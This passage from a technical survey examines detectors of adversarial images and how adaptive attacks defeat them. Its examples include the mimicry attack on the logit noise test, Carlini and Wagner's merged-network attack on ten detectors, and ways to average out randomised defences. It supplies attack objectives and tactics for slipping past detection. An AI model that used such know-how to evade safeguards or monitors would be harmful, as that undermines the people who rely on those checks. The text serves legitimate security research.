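$$\min_\delta\; f(x+\delta) + \alpha\big(D(x+\delta) + p_D(t \mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the target class $t$, and $\alpha = 5$. The sign of the detector term looks wrong. The detector flags images for which $D$ and $p_D$ are low, so an attacker who minimises them makes the images *easier* to detect. The term should have a minus sign.

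The printed sign is probably an error, because a search over values of $\alpha$ found that 5 produced the most images that got past both networks. With that sign, a larger $\alpha$ would work against the attacker, so the best value should have been near zero. The published code is worth checking before relying on the result.

They ran the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the detector's threshold set so that it flagged 14% of benign images. Oblivious attacks almost never succeeded. With no limit on the perturbation, the adaptive attack succeeded on every image, although it needed larger changes and more steps than an attack on the classifier alone. Wang and colleagues note that an attack takes hundreds of steps, while the detector runs once. The computation required may deter someone who wants to alter millions of images, but not someone who needs only one.

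### Patches that people can see

Some attackers do not need to hide their changes. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of the scene, such as a sticker on a road sign. The attacker may choose any colours inside the patch but cannot change anything outside it. In *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) suspected that such obvious changes would be easier to detect, and tested the method of Qin and colleagues on patches.

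Because a patch has to work in many pictures and positions, the attacker averages the loss over many images, locations and rotations, and adjusts the patch to reduce the average. This technique is called expectation over transformation. The adaptive version adds the reconstruction error, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss. Deng, Rahman and Wright tried 14 values of $\lambda$. The patches covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones did not fool the classifiers. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of patched images that fooled the classifier, and the second is the undetected rate.

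| Network | Accuracy on benign images | Attack that ignores the detector | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.8% | 30.7 / 23.5 | 44.9 / 35.6 |
| Capsule | 68.0% | 56.5 / 27.1 | 56.8 / 47.2 |
| Modified capsule | 76.2% | 38.0 / 24.8 | 36.5 / 29.4 |

They conclude that the detector keeps some of its effectiveness against adaptive patches. From their figures, it caught between 17% and 21% of the adaptive patches that fooled the classifier, which helps a little but is far from an adequate defence. The undetected rates were much lower on MNIST (at most 0.6%) and SVHN (at most about 11%), mainly because the patches rarely fooled those classifiers.

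The attacks may also have been weak. On the ordinary network, the adaptive patch fooled the classifier more often than the patch that ignored the detector, even though the adaptive patch also had to evade the detector. A well-optimised attack without that extra goal should do at least as well, so the search for the simpler patch probably didn't find the best one.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

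If pixel distance is the weak point, a detector can instead compare the network's responses to the original and rebuilt images. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) does this for vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and compute how much attention each tile should give to the others. The network predicts the class from the classification token, a list of numbers that collects information from all the tiles.

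ViTGuard hides a random half of an image's tiles and uses a masked autoencoder trained on benign images to fill them in from the rest. The reconstruction does not depend on the predicted class. ViTGuard relies on the filled-in tiles to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, so that the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt image. It runs the original and rebuilt images through the classifier and measures two $L_2$ distances, one between their attention patterns and one between their classification tokens. Either distance can be used to flag an image.

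Sun and colleagues compared these distances with plain reconstruction error, using the same autoencoder on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For oblivious Carlini-Wagner images, the AUROC was 0.63 with reconstruction error, 0.94 with attention and 0.99 with the classification token. For a patch attack that altered only 4 of the 196 tiles, the scores were 0.67, 0.99 and 0.78, in the same order. To avoid missing a small patch, they ran the autoencoder twice in this test and rebuilt every tile. The same reconstruction can therefore be nearly useless or very useful, depending on how the detector compares it with the original.

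Training uses no adversarial images, but Sun and colleagues chose the layer for the comparison based on its results on FGSM images. The autoencoder also takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, twelve times as long as the classifier.

An adaptive attack that adds both distances to the Carlini-Wagner objective fooled the classifier on 55.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The detector reduced this to 24.3% at a false positive rate of 1%, and to 6.7% at 5%. On the ImageNet subset, the corresponding figures were 42.4%, 11.6% and 5.6%.

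These are some of the better adaptive results for reconstruction on colour images, but they may partly reflect a weak attack. The adaptive attack failed to change the class about half the time, whereas the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack had reduced the accuracy of these classifiers to below 0.3%. Either evading the detector is very difficult or the search was poor. Sun and colleagues say that the random choice of tiles makes the attacker's optimisation harder. An attacker can reduce this difficulty by averaging gradients over many random choices, as with BATer's random weights.

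### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

Generators have improved greatly since Wang and colleagues trained theirs. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and text-to-image versions can draw almost anything from a short description. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to draw a new picture from the attacked model's description of the original. This description can be a classifier's predicted class, or a caption or answer from a model that handles both images and text.

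The new picture will not match the original pixel by pixel, even for a benign image. The detector therefore passes both through image encoders, networks that summarise the content of a picture as a list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$S = \frac{z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{gen}}}{\|z_{\text{in}}\|\,\|z_{\text{gen}}\|}.$$

A low similarity suggests that the description does not fit the original. Using encoders for the comparison partly avoids the problem of the sofa behind the dog, because they can represent two dogs in different rooms similarly.

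To make evasion harder, the detector picks the generator and encoders at random from a larger collection and adds a little noise to the encoders' parameters each time. With ten encoders and the least noise, the average similarity for one classifier was 0.65 on benign images and 0.50 to 0.53 on images from five standard attacks. Detection accuracy was 89% to 98% for four models that write captions or answer questions about images. Fares and colleagues set the threshold where the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate was largest. Setting it this way requires examples of attacks.

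The random choices also make the threshold harder to set. With a single encoder, the average similarity of benign images for the same classifier ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across noise settings. In one setting, adversarial images averaged 0.67 to 0.71, higher than the benign average in another. A threshold that suits one combination can therefore fail for another, and Fares and colleagues recommend recalibrating it.

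Fares and colleagues designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows every generator and encoder in the collection. The attacked model outputs words, which have no gradient, so the attacker generates the picture from the real words but replaces this step with a trainable approximation when computing gradients. The researchers report that the detector remains useful under this attack, and argue that the random choices make a full attack computationally intractable.

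That argument seems too strong. In a targeted attack, the attacker already knows which class the model will predict if the attack works. An attacker who wants the prediction "cat" can generate cat pictures in advance and then alter the original image so that its encoder outputs resemble theirs, without computing any gradient through the diffusion model. Averaging over the known encoders compensates for much of the randomness. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes PGD combined with this kind of averaging as the most effective attack on a related defence that uses diffusion models to remove perturbations.

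A diffusion model can also provide an anomaly score without reconstructing the image. The expected perturbation score, from 2023, averages the model's "score" (its estimate of how an image should change to become more probable) over several perturbed copies of the image. Like ViTGuard, this method does not use the predicted class.

Recent results on a related task suggest that an attacker can easily control diffusion-based reconstruction. Detectors of AI-generated images often rebuild an image with a diffusion model and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that such a model made the image. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three of these detectors on images from four generators, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each. A 100-step PGD attack on the detector, with a budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated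 Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* traces the weakness of a similar group of detectors to their use of the generator's own autoencoder to calculate the error.

The comparison is not exact, because these attackers had to fool only one model. Someone attacking a classifier protected by MirrorCheck must also change the predicted class and make the altered image resemble a new picture of that class. But the results show that a powerful generator is not enough to make the reconstruction error hard to manipulate.

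## The case for measuring feature distance and stability under small changes

Reconstruction detectors work poorly on photographs because they first have to reconstruct the image. It takes less computation to examine the features $z$ that the network computes from the image. Supporters of this approach argue that, in feature space, an adversarial image should lie far from the benign images of its predicted class, because the attack only has to raise one class score and need not make the image resemble that class in other ways. They also argue that the network's output should be less stable for an adversarial image, because the attack fits the perturbation to one exact image, and weak noise or filtering partly undoes its effect.

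Measuring both feature distance and stability under small changes makes sense if benign images fill broad regions of feature space and attacks end up in narrow pockets outside them. However, an attacker only needs to cross a class boundary, and one who knows what the detector measures can look for a crossing that is close to the benign regions and stable under small changes.

### Density, distance and dimension

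The best-known distance measures date from 2017 and 2018. Feinman and colleagues, whose dropout detector came up earlier, also used kernel density. It compares the features $z$ of a new image with the features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of benign images of the predicted class:

$$\text{density}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(z - z_j).$$

The kernel $K$ is largest when two points coincide and shrinks as they move apart, so a low density means few benign images are nearby.

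Kimin Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance in 2018. It measures how far $z$ lies from the average $\mu_c$ of class $c$, relative to how much benign images vary in that direction:

$$M_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second distance is larger because benign images seldom have one feature high and the other low. Lee and colleagues measured this distance in several layers and combined the results with a logistic regression trained on benign and adversarial images.

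Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Xingjun Ma and colleagues applied to adversarial images in 2018, measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as one moves away from a point. On a flat surface, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid volume eight times as many. With $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ as the distances to the $k$ nearest benign images, the estimate is

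$$\text{LID}(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Nearest-neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The second pattern is typical of a point off the surface on which benign images lie, because its neighbours are all at similar distances. The estimate uses only ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change it.

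### Pulling the classes apart

These measures work best when each class forms a tight cluster, but ordinary training only requires the classes to be separable at the last layer. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, therefore leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small auxiliary network to each of several intermediate layers. Each one compresses the layer's features to a shorter list $p$, scales it to length 1 and learns a centre for every class. Training on benign images maximises

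$$\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $p$ and the centre of class $j$, $y$ is the correct class and $s$ is a scaling constant. The margin $m$ makes the image count as further from its own centre than it is, so training keeps pulling it inwards after the class is already right. An existing detector then works on the new features.

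Mizrahi and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, six ImageNet classes and a collection of mammal photographs, and reported the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. The best version used Deep Neural Rejection, an older detector that checks for disagreement between classifiers attached to different layers. With a budget of 8/255, the auxiliary networks raised its average F1 from 0.69 to 0.80 on FGSM, from 0.78 to 0.95 on PGD, from 0.78 to 0.88 on Carlini-Wagner and from 0.78 to 0.86 on AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

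These scores overstate how well the method works. If half the images are adversarial, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.67. The older detector scored almost the same in many of the tests, so much of the average gain comes from cases in which it had not worked at all. Where it had worked, the new features could lower the score. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, F1 on AutoAttack fell from 0.99 to 0.93. Training needs no adversarial images, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 separately for each attack, network and dataset, which a defender could not do. They did not run an adaptive attack.

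### Testing a batch of images

A single image may have unusual features by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a whole batch of such images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of benign ones, using one statistic for feature distance and another for stability under small changes.

The variance discrepancy compares how spread out the features are. With a similarity measure $\ell$ that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the spread of a set $A$ is

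$$V(A) = 1 - \text{average of } \ell(z_i, z_j) \text{ over all pairs in } A,$$

and the statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the batch and the reference set. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures stability. It adds Gaussian noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both statistics, giving less weight to information that they share.

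The detector sets its threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch with the reference set, repeatedly splits the pool at random and recomputes the statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original statistic is higher than 95% of the recomputed ones. If benign images come from the same distribution as the reference set, the probability of flagging a batch of them is at most 5%. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also cause the detector to flag a batch.

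With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PGD at 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images, while an earlier test that mainly compares average features flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues also attacked each statistic directly, lowering it while fooling the classifier. The table shows the share of adversarial batches flagged.

| Statistic | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
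|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Covariance discrepancy | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Feature spread was the stronger signal until the attacker targeted it, but instability under noise was harder to remove. Combining the two gave an encouragingly high score, though this may be partly because the combined statistic is harder for the attacker to optimise.

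The bigger limitation is that every image in these batches was adversarial. In batches of 50 that were 80% benign, USAD flagged only 35%, while the variance discrepancy alone flagged 78%. If 1 image in 10,000 is adversarial, nearly every adversarial image will be the only one in its batch, which should make it even harder to detect. A million images would also make 20,000 batches and produce up to about 1,000 false alarms, with no indication of which image in each batch to inspect.

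### Squeezing and adding noise

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017, tests stability by simplifying the image. It reduces the number of colour levels or smooths neighbouring pixels, then compares the network's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. Reducing the colour levels can erase small changes to the image. With eight levels per value instead of 256, the levels are about 36 steps apart, so a change of 8 steps alters the rounded value only about 22% of the time.

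*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) quotes feature squeezing's published results on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate below 5%, it caught all $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner images but only 55% of PGD images, whose perturbations are larger. Its designers used only MNIST to test it against attackers who knew of the defence, and found that it was not immune. In the 2025 tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, it had the highest average F1 on FGSM, but with a VGG-16 on ImageNet its F1 was only 0.13 on Carlini-Wagner and 0.10 on AutoAttack. Flagging every image would have scored far higher, so squeezing probably changed the model's output less for most of these adversarial images than for benign ones.

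Roth and colleagues used noise and looked at the direction in which the output moves. Let $Z$ be the logits, $y$ the predicted class and $k$ a rival. For random noise $\eta$, the test computes how much the rival gains on average:

$$g_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_k - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_k - Z(x)_y\big].$$

The test then subtracts the mean gain $\mu_{y,k}$ for benign images and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,k}$. If the result exceeds a threshold for any rival class, the test flags the image and suggests that rival as the correct class.

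Suppose a classifier gives an altered image of a truck a logit of 10 for "cat" and 7 for "truck", and that the average logits after adding noise are 8 and 7.5. The "truck" logit minus the "cat" logit has risen from −3 to −0.5, an increase of 2.5. If the average increase for benign cat images is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised score is $(2.5-0.3)/0.4 = 5.5$.

Roth and colleagues found that PGD adversarial images on CIFAR-10 were farther from the nearest class boundary than benign images, with average $L_2$ distances of 0.37 and 0.27 respectively. This conflicts with the usual explanation for the instability, which Zhou and colleagues also give, that adversarial images lie close to a boundary. Roth and colleagues proposed instead that an adversarial image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class, so random steps tend to lead back to that class. The 2021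 Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector applies a similar idea to changes in the boundary itself.

With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the noise test caught 99.1% of PGD images at a false positive rate of 0.2%. On ImageNet, with a smaller attack budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% at a false positive rate of 1.9% or less. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the classifier still predicts the wrong class when noise is added. The test caught 71.4% of these images on the wide ResNet, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew of the test could not evade it.

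### How mimicry defeated the noise test

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, pointed out that surviving the noise is the wrong goal for the attacker. The test checks whether the logits move abnormally, so an attacker should make them move as they do for a benign image. For each class $t$, their attack first records the average logits of benign images without noise, $h_t$, and with noise, $h'_t$. It then uses 50 steps of PGD, with the usual budget of 8/255, to minimise

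$$\alpha\,\|Z(x') - h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|Z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.25.$$

They rebuilt the noise test for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and added a stronger version, a small neural network that receives the logits with and without noise. The table gives detection rates for one noise level. Each attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

| Detector | False positive rate | Carlini-Wagner loss | Same loss averaged over noise | Mimicry |
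|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 1% | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Noise test | 5% | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network | 1% | 99.9% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 5% | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

At all four noise levels tested, the noise test caught at most 0.3% of the mimicry images at the stricter threshold and 2.2% at the looser one. Both rates are below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged benign images more often than adversarial ones.

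Training on the new attack did not solve the problem. A detector trained on mimicry images caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted the new detector. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the detection rate was 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial images. Tests on one network and one dataset cannot establish that in general, but they show that the cone came from the attacks in use and that a small adversarial perturbation need not produce one.

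*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a second successful white-box attack on the noise test. It also repeats the criticism that such tests are based on the mistaken belief that a test built for certain adversarial images will work for all of them.

### Attacks that were missing from training

A detector trained on known attacks can fail against a different attack even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* that many detectors, including those of Lee and Ma, learn from known attacks and use the same attacks to choose their settings. For example, a logistic regression over several layers learns which layers show unusual distances under those attacks. Another attack may disturb different layers or move the features in the opposite direction, and the learned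 weights then cause the detector to misclassify inputs.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mahalanobis detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With a ResNet-34, a version tuned separately for each attack had an AUROC of 0.92 on PGD images, while a version that did not assume knowledge of the attack scored 0.13, far below chance. On FGSM images, both versions scored 0.92, and their scores were also identical for each of the other three networks, which suggests that the second version had been tuned on FGSM.

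The same change reduced the AUROC on PGD from 0.999 to 0.83 for a wide ResNet but raised it slightly, from 0.97 to 0.98, for a ConvNeXt. A designer cannot tell in advance whether the change will help or hurt detection, because finding out would require examples of the unseen attack.

### Asking CLIP whether a picture looks altered

Recent detectors apply both arguments to models that link images and text. The best known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

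Krakover and colleagues use CLIP as an outside observer of another classifier. Their detector, A4D, published in June 2026, works as follows.

1. Write ten prompts that describe an altered picture, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each prompt and each of 200 benign images.
3. Standardise the similarities for each prompt and find the weighted combination that varies most across the benign images.
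4. Apply the same standardisation and weights to a new image. A high total suggests an attack.

The detector needs no access to the classifier. Across four classifiers and seven attacks, six of them white-box, its average AUROC for each classifier ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. AUROC was at least 0.94 for FGSM and at least 0.95 for PGD, but between 0.63 and 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which searches for the shortest path across a class boundary. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these two attacks tend to follow the edges in the picture, while those from the other attacks look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

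A comparison in the same experiment supports that explanation. On FGSM images, a simple wavelet estimate of image noise matched A4D for the wide ResNet and beat it for the ResNet-34, 0.996 to 0.947. The noise estimate did no better than chance on Carlini-Wagner images, so CLIP does help detect those. But if A4D mostly responds to noise, it may, like LiBRe, raise false alarms on grainy photographs.

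A4D is also less independent of known attacks than the term "zero-shot" suggests. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by their performance on a validation set, where "An image with noise" worked but "A noisy image" was useless. They report no adaptive attack. CLIP's parameters are public and A4D's score is a weighted sum of similarities, so an attacker could use gradient descent to lower the score while fooling the classifier.

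### Distances inside image-text models

When an attack targets the image-text model itself, a detector can measure distances among the model's embeddings. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compares an image with a random batch of benign ones, using kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, LID or the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the method with a theorem that if benign embeddings lie close to some surface and adversarial ones lie well away from it, an adversarial embedding is, on average, further from a random benign embedding than a benign one is. The stated conditions do not guarantee this conclusion. For example, if the benign embeddings form a long, thin cloud, a point just outside its middle is closer to most of them than a benign point at either end is. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

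Many of those results are excellent. For a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all four scores had an AUROC of at least 0.966 on five datasets against oblivious attacks with a budget of 8/255. But an attacker can defeat some distance measures without knowing about them. The scores were less reliable on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text into a joint representation. When the attack targeted that representation, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.81 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.79 for LID and 0.52 for nearest neighbours.

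The adaptive attack adds the detector's score to its objective, so that it lowers the score while attacking the model. The table shows the AUROC before and after this change for attacks on images from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. TCL is another model that merges image and text.

| Model | Nearest neighbours, oblivious | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
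|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detector as robust in this setting. That is hard to accept for nearest neighbours, which did little better than guessing on two of the models, or for LID on the vision transformer, where it did even worse. LID did better elsewhere, scoring 0.84 to 0.93 against the same attack on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs.

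Even these figures may overstate LID's performance. The attacker computed LID from 20 neighbours, while the CLIP detectors used 100, so the attack lowered a somewhat different quantity from the one the detectors measured. For attacks on the joint representation of TCL, LID detected the adaptive version better than the oblivious one (0.92 compared with 0.85 on Flickr30k), which suggests that the attack was poorly tuned.

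### Response profiles over many prompts

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) combines distance and stability in one detector. The detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. These describe how strongly each category responds, whether related prompts respond alike, how far the two strongest categories are from their benign averages, and how much the responses change when the detector slightly shifts, blurs or adjusts the image. A small neural network trained on benign and adversarial images turns the numbers into a score.

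The experiments covered three CLIP-style models on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. The five attacks included PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and one that warps the image instead of changing pixel values directly. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.9995. After training on PGD alone, it was between 0.90 and 0.998 on the other four. The drop could still be noticeable. For one model, the AUROC on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.996 to 0.904.

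In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with PGD images and a false positive rate of 5%, the category measurements alone caught 74% of attacks. Adding the two stability measurements raised this to 88%, and all 43 numbers together reached 93%. The detector makes three extra passes through the image encoder, which raise the time per image from about 6 milliseconds for a simple confidence check to 29.

The extra work does not always improve detection. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the models, that confidence check, which uses only the probability of the top class, had a higher AUROC than the full detector on four of the five attacks. On STL-10 the confidence check was much worse, so the full detector is more consistent across datasets.

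Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested their detector against attacks that take it into account. Its average AUROC over three attacks was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and LID, each under attacks aimed at it. Their paper gives little detail on how the attacks combined fooling the classifier with evading the detector, or how extensive the search was. The noise test also looked robust against its designers' own adaptive attack until Hosseini and colleagues attacked it with a better objective.

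## The case that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Sceptics expect almost any detector to fail as the noise test did, once someone finds the right attack. They think adversarial images have nothing in common except that the classifier gets them wrong. An attacker can choose among an enormous number of slightly altered images, and some will look normal by whatever measure the detector uses.

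In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors, nearly all that existed at the time. In 2021, Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that no attack up to a given size can evade could use it to build a classifier that withstands attacks up to half that size. Nobody has built such a classifier for large perturbations, so a detector that appears to withstand them has probably not faced a strong enough attack.

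### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner examined the ten designs in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Three trained a network to recognise adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compared the statistics of benign and adversarial images, and two checked whether the prediction changed under dropout or blurring.

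Each design faced up to three attackers. One was unaware of the detector, and one had full knowledge of it. The third knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but had neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trained a copy on other images, made adversarial images that fooled the copy, and relied on those images to fool the original too.

Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the oblivious attacker. One, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, passes activations from inside the classifier to a second network. It caught 99% of FGSM images, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, at a false positive rate of 28%. Another design tests whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, it could not distinguish adversarial images from benign ones even with all 10,000 test images.

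To fool a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". With $K$ ordinary classes, logits $Z(x)_i$, anomaly score $s(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the extra class gets the score

$$G(x)_{K+1} = \big(1 + s(x) - \tau\big)\max_{i \le K} Z(x)_i .$$

If $s(x)$ exceeds $\tau$, the extra class scores higher than every ordinary class (as long as the highest ordinary logit is positive). Otherwise, the merged network keeps the classifier's prediction. Any image that the merged network assigns to a wrong ordinary class is therefore both misclassified and undetected, and the standard Carlini-Wagner attack can search for such an image without modification.

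The table shows the average $L_2$ change that the fully informed attacker needed.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
| Extra class for adversarial images | 2.26 | less than 5% more |
| Separate network that reads the image | 2.31 | less than 5% more |
| Network that reads inner activations | – | 0.23 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | already failed against oblivious attacks |
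| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

By their count, five of the ten designs made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder and two helped only on simple images. An attacker could also succeed without access to the detector. Against the extra-class design, images made on a copy succeeded 98% of the time and needed only 4% more change than the same kind of attack on an unprotected classifier.

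### Why MNIST gave the wrong impression

One PCA detector, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, relied on the fact that adversarial digits make more use of the last principal components than benign digits do. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of a black frame. The last 74 components mostly describe these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. A standard attack isn't constrained to keep the border pixels at zero, so it changes them slightly, and the detector detects these changes.

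The signal came from the blank border left when MNIST's makers centred the digits. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared there. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid changing the last components.

Kernel density also failed to carry over from MNIST to CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time and so usually looked more normal by this measure. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method works on MNIST because it amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbours, which is already a fairly robust way to classify digits.

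### Why dropout was the hardest to defeat

Feinman's dropout detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. When the attacker didn't account for the detector, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner put its uncertainty score into the merged network above, the detector still caught 60% of the images.

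The problem was the attack's objective. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, while logits usually differ by about one. No single constant could balance the two, and gradient descent got stuck. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the objective altogether. They fixed several random choices of which neurons to switch off, which gave them several ordinary networks $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, and minimised the sum of the attack losses:

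$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{Z_j}(x').$$

If all of these networks assign the image to the target class, another randomly chosen network probably will too, and the outputs will hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

An image that fools many versions of a network needs a larger change than one that fools a single version. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ change was 1.1, five times as large as for the unprotected classifier. An attacker needs about the same change to make images that transfer to a separately trained network, so dropout had removed much of the advantage of knowing the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work, but a change of this size is still invisible on CIFAR-10.

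The failed attempt also affects how to read other papers, because a designer who had stopped after it would have reported that the detector catches 60% of adaptive attacks.

### Whether any property is intrinsic

Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors and concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". The word "known" matters because ten failures don't rule out an eleventh design that works. Since they wrote a separate attack for each detector, showing that a new design fails always requires a new attack.

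Hosseini and colleagues argue that we should expect more detectors to fail because many of them check a property that a network does not need in order to classify well, such as how its logits respond to noise. Training does not tie such a property to the correct answer, so an attacker can make the network misclassify an image while keeping the property's value normal. Class-conditional reconstruction is partly an exception because it checks whether an image resembles its predicted class, and an image that really does may no longer count as adversarial.

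### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr replaced the case-by-case argument with a general one. Let $g$ be a classifier and detector combined that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a benign image $x$ of class $y$: it outputs $y$ for $x$ itself and never a wrong class within $\epsilon$ of $x$. From $g$, Tramèr builds a classifier $h$ that never rejects:

1. Run $g$ on the incoming image $\hat x$. If $g$ outputs a class, return that class.
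2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts.
3. Return the class that $g$ gives to this image. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has changed $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, its answer must be $y$, because $\hat x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come up empty, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may of course find some other accepted image $x'$ instead. By the triangle inequality,

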